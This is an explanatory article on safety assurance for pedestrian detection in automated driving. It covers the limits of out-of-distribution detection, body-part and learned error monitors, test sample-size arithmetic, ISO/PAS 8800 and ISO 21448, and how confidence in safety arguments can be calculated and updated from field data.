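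The lead on RoadObstacle is weaker evidence than it appears. Maskomaly was the only rival with a result there. The authors had produced that result themselves with its published code, and an average precision of 1% means that it hardly worked. The test labels in the benchmark behind RoadAnomaly and RoadObstacle are secret, so the authors could compute figures only on images with public labels. For RoadAnomaly they list just ten such images, alongside 100 with secret labels. They also measured the false-positive rate at a detection rate of 95% "or" at the highest rate a method reached. Changing the threshold can't recover an object that CutLER didn't outline, so some of the low false-positive rates may have been measured at detection rates below 95%.

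PROWL often fails when the image is too dark for objects to stand out, and it does worse on small, distant ones. It can also raise a false alarm over anything missing from its list of known categories. On railway scenes, with only six categories listed, PROWL without CutLER marked trees and buildings as unknown. Adding CutLER removed most of these false alarms because the trees and buildings were in the background, but it still marked an ordinary car beside the track as unknown. On 20 street scenes from India, PROWL with CutLER found the animals on the road with an average overlap (IoU) of 56%, but it often marked harmless objects too.

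Errors in the labels also carry over to PROWL. In Cityscapes, the label "road" includes the visible part of the test car with its Mercedes logo, so PROWL learned to classify a Mercedes logo as road. Still, adding a category takes a handful of outlined examples, while an ordinary detector would need retraining. PROWL might also help with the pedestrian in a carnival costume, because it could match the figure to its prototypes for "person" or mark it as unknown, and the car could brake in either case.

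### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An unfamiliar input is only one cause of error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should therefore judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* (2022) makes the same complaint about how researchers define the out-of-distribution detection task.

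Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was possible because they knew which dataset each test image came from. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. When the unfamiliar images showed new categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median test, all of them on familiar images. It missed even more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, for example blurred or brightened.

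The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses could be much larger on the road, because it depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. A hypothetical network that is wrong on 6% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones would make 60 errors on 1,000 familiar images and 800 errors on 800 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would catch the 800, or 93% of all errors. If only 10 images in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the network would make about 59 errors on the other 990, and the detector would catch 10 errors out of 69, or 14%.

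The detector may also reject correct predictions. In one example from the paper, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. Rejecting an object from a new category can't discard a correct prediction, because the network has no correct label for it. This is the best argument for PROWL, which looks for such objects.

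Roscher's own work supports much of the objection. In the robot study, Haider and colleagues trained an arm to move a box and then changed the task, for example by doubling the box's size in each dimension. All three OOD detectors detected the change with an AUROC of 0.99. They then checked whether the alarm came early enough to prevent the arm from dropping the box. It did in 83% to 98% of the dangerous cases, but the false-positive rate was between 98% and 100%. Detecting that the box was unfamiliar therefore hardly helped to predict an accident, and Haider and colleagues call OOD detection "overly sensitive but not very specific". The figures don't apply to a car, because the arm worked from exact positions in a simulation, without a camera, but the distinction between unfamiliar and dangerous still applies.

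### Looking for missed people

*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Franziska Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023), with Roscher as third author, describes a monitor that targets errors directly. It uses the fact that a detector may miss a whole person but still find a hand or a leg. The monitor compares the boxes around people with boxes around eight kinds of body part, such as head, torso and foot. If a body part lies largely outside every person box, the monitor warns that the detector may have missed someone. Unlike the uncertainty methods, this can work even when a pedestrian has no person box.

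Three versions were tested on 11,691 photographs from COCO. The simplest used a second detector for people as the check. Another used a separate detector for body parts, and the last used a single network trained to detect people and body parts together. The table shows how many of the images with at least one missed person triggered a warning.

| Person detector | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for both |
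|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

Between 77% and 87% of the warnings were correct. The second person detector did badly, presumably because it tended to miss the same people as the first. Detecting body parts clearly works better, and using a single network for both tasks needs less computing power, which suits a car. In the best case, the single network also halved the number of images in which the detector reported a person who wasn't there. The monitor itself was poor at catching these false detections.

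The paper's summary mentions a reduction in missed people "by factors of up to 9", which is easy to misread. The authors counted the missed people that the monitor pointed out and subtracted the body parts it wrongly reported where there was nobody. The result was up to nine times as high as with a second person detector. Even at its best, the monitor gave no warning for about half the images with a missed person. The test also left out people whose boxes were smaller than about 47 by 47 pixels, though a car needs to see distant pedestrians early. A bulky costume may also hide the body parts the monitor looks for.

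In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) train a monitor on a detector's errors. They work at two other Fraunhofer institutes, and Roscher isn't an author. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on COCO photographs and labelled each image "unsafe" if the detector missed anyone. The monitor takes the detector's internal features and a description of the same image from DINO, a predecessor of the network in PROWL. It converts both into lists of 64 numbers and learns to make the lists similar for safe images and dissimilar for unsafe ones. The system then rejects images when the similarity is too low.

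YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people without a monitor and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Three standard out-of-distribution methods raised the figure to only about 65%, which supports Guérin and colleagues' case for targeting errors. But the detector still missed roughly one person in six in the accepted images. Part of the gain may also come from rejecting images of crowds, which are more likely to contain a missed person, and a car in a city centre can't reject every crowd.

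The monitor's advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather. On average the detector found 34.2% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, against 32.8% with the best of the three OOD methods. In rain, snow and fog, the conditions that matter most for driving, it found 71.4%, against 68.3%. The monitor had learned from errors on ordinary photographs, so it too had trouble with unfamiliar images.

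## What testing cannot show and what a safety argument needs

A monitor can fail in the same conditions as the network, so a car maker needs evidence of how often the two fail together on real streets. The car maker could test them on more data, but measuring rare failures takes an enormous amount of it.

### How many tests are enough

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Roscher. Suppose a network misses a share $p$ of all pedestrians, and engineers test it on $n$ pedestrians picked independently from those the car will meet. The probability that they see no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, they need so many tests that a network with a failure rate of $p$ would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

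$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, a test must include about 3 million pedestrians with no misses. If there is one miss, it must include about 4.7 million.

In the University of Stuttgart slides *Hey KITT can I trust you*, Weyrich (2022) quotes a well-known figure of this kind, 275 million miles of driving. The formula gives that figure if a failure means a road death and the rate to beat is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. Weyrich objects that this approach requires too much driving and still leaves open which scenarios the car has to handle.

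A camera that takes 30 images a second records three million in about 28 hours, but those images are not independent. A pedestrian who is in view for five seconds appears in 150 of them, in the same coat and the same light. If the network misses her in one image, it will probably miss her in the next, so the 150 images provide little more evidence than a few independent ones. If each pedestrian counts once and the car meets a new one every ten seconds, the test takes almost a year of driving day and night.

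Testing also reveals little about rare situations. If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a bulky costume, 3 million pedestrians include about 30 in costume. Even if the network detects all 30, the same formula supports only the claim that it misses fewer than about 10% of people in costumes. Real test sets are far smaller and may contain no costumes. Engineers can generate the missing images by computer, as the German research project KI Absicherung did for pedestrians, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*. They then have to show that the network responds to generated images of costumes as it does to real ones, and they still need to know how common costumes are on the street.

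Retraining also weakens the evidence engineers already have. If they add pictures of costumes and train again, many of the network's weights change, so the earlier successes may not carry over to the new version. They can easily test the new version on the old recordings. But if they do this after every change and keep whichever version scores best, they gradually fit the network to the test images, and a good score becomes weaker evidence of how it will perform on new streets.

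The same thing can happen to a whole research field that competes on a few public datasets. This may be one reason Roscher spent about six minutes of his 2024 interview with The Next Byte on the harm benchmark-driven development can do.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in the table are invented.

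| Area | Example | What test data can do | What a runtime monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | Confirm that detection still works after a change | Little, and it may raise false alarms |
| Known, hazardous | A person half hidden by a parked car | Measure the error rate and test improvements | Catch some of the remaining errors |
| Unknown, hazardous | A sofa on the road, before anyone has thought of it | Reveal the problem if a sofa happens to turn up | Warn of an object that nobody foresaw |
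| Unknown, not hazardous | An odd sculpture beside the road | Reveal that it is harmless, if it turns up | Little, and it may stop the car for nothing |

Engineers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to find as many unknown ones as they can. They can't select test images for a scenario they haven't thought of, so they depend on long drives, which need the sample sizes calculated above. A monitor can act in a scenario that nobody tested, which is the best reason for Roscher's insistence on one.

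### What a monitor adds

Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of images and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. Then

$$0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.001$$

so the car accepts a wrong output on 0.1% of images. This is the remaining error rate from the 2020 benchmark that Roscher co-wrote. The body-part monitor he helped to develop gave no warning for about half the images with a missed person, so with that miss rate 0.5% would remain.

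For the other 0.9% of images, the alarm improves safety only if the car has a fallback. If the fallback fails in 5% of those cases, it adds 0.045 percentage points, and the total rises to 0.145%. A human driver can be the fallback. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians and has a "safety cage", a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. If SMIRK misses someone, the driver can still brake. A driverless car has only its own sensors and software, and it can't brake at every alarm, because needless emergency braking may cause rear-end collisions.

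Engineers must test the monitor too, and this requires errors by the network, which are rare if the network is good. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of errors, it must catch all of about 30 errors. If the network is wrong on 1% of images, finding 30 errors takes about 3,000 images. To bring the remaining error rate down to one in a million, the monitor may miss only one error in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 errors, all caught, and therefore about 3 million images. Showing the same error rate for a network with no monitor also takes about 3 million images, so although the monitor makes the car safer, it doesn't reduce the testing needed if engineers rely on this kind of evidence alone.

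A monitor would greatly reduce the testing needed if its failures were independent of the network's. Two independent detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss the same one only once in a million, and about 3,000 tests of each would be enough. But this assumption can fail badly. Roscher and his co-authors tried a second person detector as a monitor, and it seldom raised the alarm when the first had missed someone. A radar would probably share fewer errors with a camera, but the car maker would still have to show that.

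### What Roscher and Burton asked of standards

Tests alone can't prove that the risk is low enough, so engineers have to combine them with other evidence in a safety argument. Roscher and Burton discussed what standards could contribute to such an argument in their 2022 online seminar. Fraunhofer IKS had announced that the seminar was for engineers and managers new to AI or to safety standards, and that it would include a question session with Ekaterina Vlasova of the testing company TÜV SÜD.

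Their main criticism was that ISO 26262 assumes a complete understanding of the system and its environment. That is a reasonable aim for conventional software, where engineers write down what the program should do and check the code against it. The standard prescribes stricter methods for more dangerous functions but does not set a failure rate for software. Nobody can write a complete description of every pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning.

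The two also pointed out that a standard can only record a consensus, so it can't supply a method that experts haven't yet agreed on. They wanted future standards to cover an acceptable level of safety, the properties of an AI system that matter for safety, effective ways to gather evidence, and an iterative lifecycle, in which engineers repeat development and assessment as they learn more. The seminar's slogan, "AI is not magic", came from Burton.

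### What ISO/PAS 8800 delivers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It meets two of the four demands fairly clearly. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems for use in a safety argument, and it has a reference lifecycle with a section on iterative development. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft also includes field data, retraining and renewed approval.

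The draft's annexes cover much of what Roscher has worked on, including confidence calibration, uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution data. Its guidance also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, including a monitor that is itself a neural network.

The specification doesn't set an acceptable level of safety. According to the draft's introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The specification leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards, and ISO 21448 in turn calls for numerical acceptance criteria but lets developers choose the numbers. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, an advertisement for its consulting, lists several principles for choosing them, including making the risk as low as reasonably practicable and achieving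 a positive risk balance, which means driving more safely than an average human. A car could drive more safely than an average human and still fail the first principle if a cheap extra sensor would have prevented some of its accidents.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives partial guidance on how to gather evidence. It has sections on categories of evidence and on the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and an annex with an example argument. But *Seminar*, a course announcement from another Fraunhofer institute, IESE, criticises the specification as too abstract to help choose measures for a particular system. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

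According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization*, Burton took a leading role in the work on the document, which explains why it resembles the wish list of 2022.

### An argument for pedestrian detection

Roscher and Philipp Schleiss teach a 13-hour SAE International course, *Machine Learning for Safety Experts*, that shows how the parts of a safety argument fit together. Engineers learn to derive safety requirements for a network from the system around it, and then to identify weaknesses that could make the network violate them. They choose measures against those weaknesses, both in development and in operation, and evaluate whether the measures work. The order matters because a test result is evidence only if it bears on a requirement, and a high benchmark score may not bear on any.

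The method might give the following table for pedestrians. This example is not from the course, but its figures come from the studies by Roscher and his colleagues.

| Requirement | Known weakness | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect each pedestrian in time to brake | Unusual clothing and postures | More such people in the training data | Detection rate for these people, with the number tested |
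| Notice when the detector has missed someone | A missed person has no box and no score | Body-part monitor | Warning for 45% to 52% of images with a missed person |
| Give confidence scores that match precision | The clean-up step can make them too high | Recalibration of the final boxes | Error of 1.6% to 1.7% on familiar images |
| Avoid objects of unknown kinds | The detector has no category for them | Out-of-distribution detector that triggers braking | Detection and false-alarm rates on road images |

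The main claim above the table might be that the risk of hitting an undetected pedestrian is acceptably low on city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. These limits on streets, light and speed define the operational design domain, the conditions for which the car is built. The argument fails as it stands because the monitor in the second row misses half the problem, which no safety engineer could accept. The car maker would have to improve the monitor, add a radar or lower the speed limit in the claim. Writing the argument down exposes this gap, which an average detection rate would have hidden.

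*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete safety argument for SMIRK, which runs in a simulator. The argument's top claim is that the pedestrian detector meets its assigned safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch covers the network's development and another its deployment. Using the system on real streets would require far more evidence, but outsiders can check each step of the argument because it is published, which they can rarely do with a car maker's argument.

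### Doubts about the argument itself

A well-organised safety argument can still be wrong, so *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) uses "assurance claim points" to mark where the argument needs further justification. In the pedestrian example, one marks the assumption that engineers know what pedestrians look like and where they appear. Another marks the step from the four requirements to the main claim, which holds only if no important weakness is missing from the table. The test results also need justification, because the test images may not represent real streets.

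Burton considers a gap between the estimated and the actual risk inevitable for any non-trivial system. He suggests compensating for it with cautious methods or safeguards elsewhere in the car. Engineers can also make the task easier by restricting where the car drives or by requiring it to detect every obstacle, human or not. Detecting every obstacle would help with the costume and the sofa, but the car would still have to distinguish pedestrians from objects, because a pedestrian may start walking.

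Most of these justifications are matters of judgement, and this is the main objection to safety arguments. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes an argument template for perception, concedes that rigour is hard to ensure when the steps are informal. Two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Many practitioners seem comfortable with this. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners and found that they preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The obstacles they named included extra work, poor guidance and doubts about the methods' trustworthiness.

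Industry and researchers are still working on the problem. KI Absicherung ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Its successor, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, has €34.5 million and runs from March 2025 to February 2028. It again uses pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity. Fraunhofer IKS co-leads the work to develop a formal basis for the safety argument. A second project of this size on the same task suggests that the first didn't produce a method that was ready for the industry to adopt.

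One result so far, from a paper Roscher did not co-author, is a way to calculate confidence in a whole argument. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give every claim degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. In a small example, they assigned full belief to all the evidence supplied and a belief of 0.95 to each step of reasoning, which gave a belief of 0.86 in the top claim. This is useful because it shows how doubts accumulate in a long argument. But part of the method requires independent pieces of evidence, and Herd and colleagues admit that evidence often isn't independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. The 0.95 was also assumed, so the result still depends on judgement, although the calculation makes that judgement explicit.

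### Evidence from the road

Continuous assurance is a better reply to the objection because it checks the judgements against new facts. Engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the safety argument, and the car or its manufacturer monitors those indicators after the sale. Schleiss and two other researchers were working on this approach by 2022.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried it on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. For $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations, they calculate

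$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. The researchers then added some uncertainty because the test data might be poor. In operation, they looked at ten images at a time and counted an image as a violation if the network missed at least half the nearby cones. Ten images without a violation give a belief of 0.83, and two violations among the ten lower it to 0.67. Confidence in the original claim rises slowly with good results but falls immediately after a violation.

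The quick penalty makes sense for safety, but the starting value is questionable. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, 106 misses among 2,440 would be strong evidence that the network fails it, yet the belief would be 0.956. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, which is no truer here than in testing. Herd and Heinemann say they want to drop this assumption.

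A bigger obstacle is that the trial took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass 300 pedestrians a day would have 3 million encounters daily, but the manufacturer would have no complete record of where the pedestrians were, so it couldn't directly count the ones the cars failed to detect. It would have to rely on indirect signs, such as low confidence scores or a radar echo where the camera detects nothing, and on reports of accidents and near misses. These can reveal that an assumption was wrong, but they can't establish a failure rate of one in a million.

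Field data also become available only once the car is driving among people, who bear the risk while the evidence is collected. Burton proposes making the environment and the task more complex only as confidence grows. A car maker could begin on a few streets in daylight, with a safety driver on board, and allow night driving after separate night tests. Each time it retrained the network, the car maker would have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applied.
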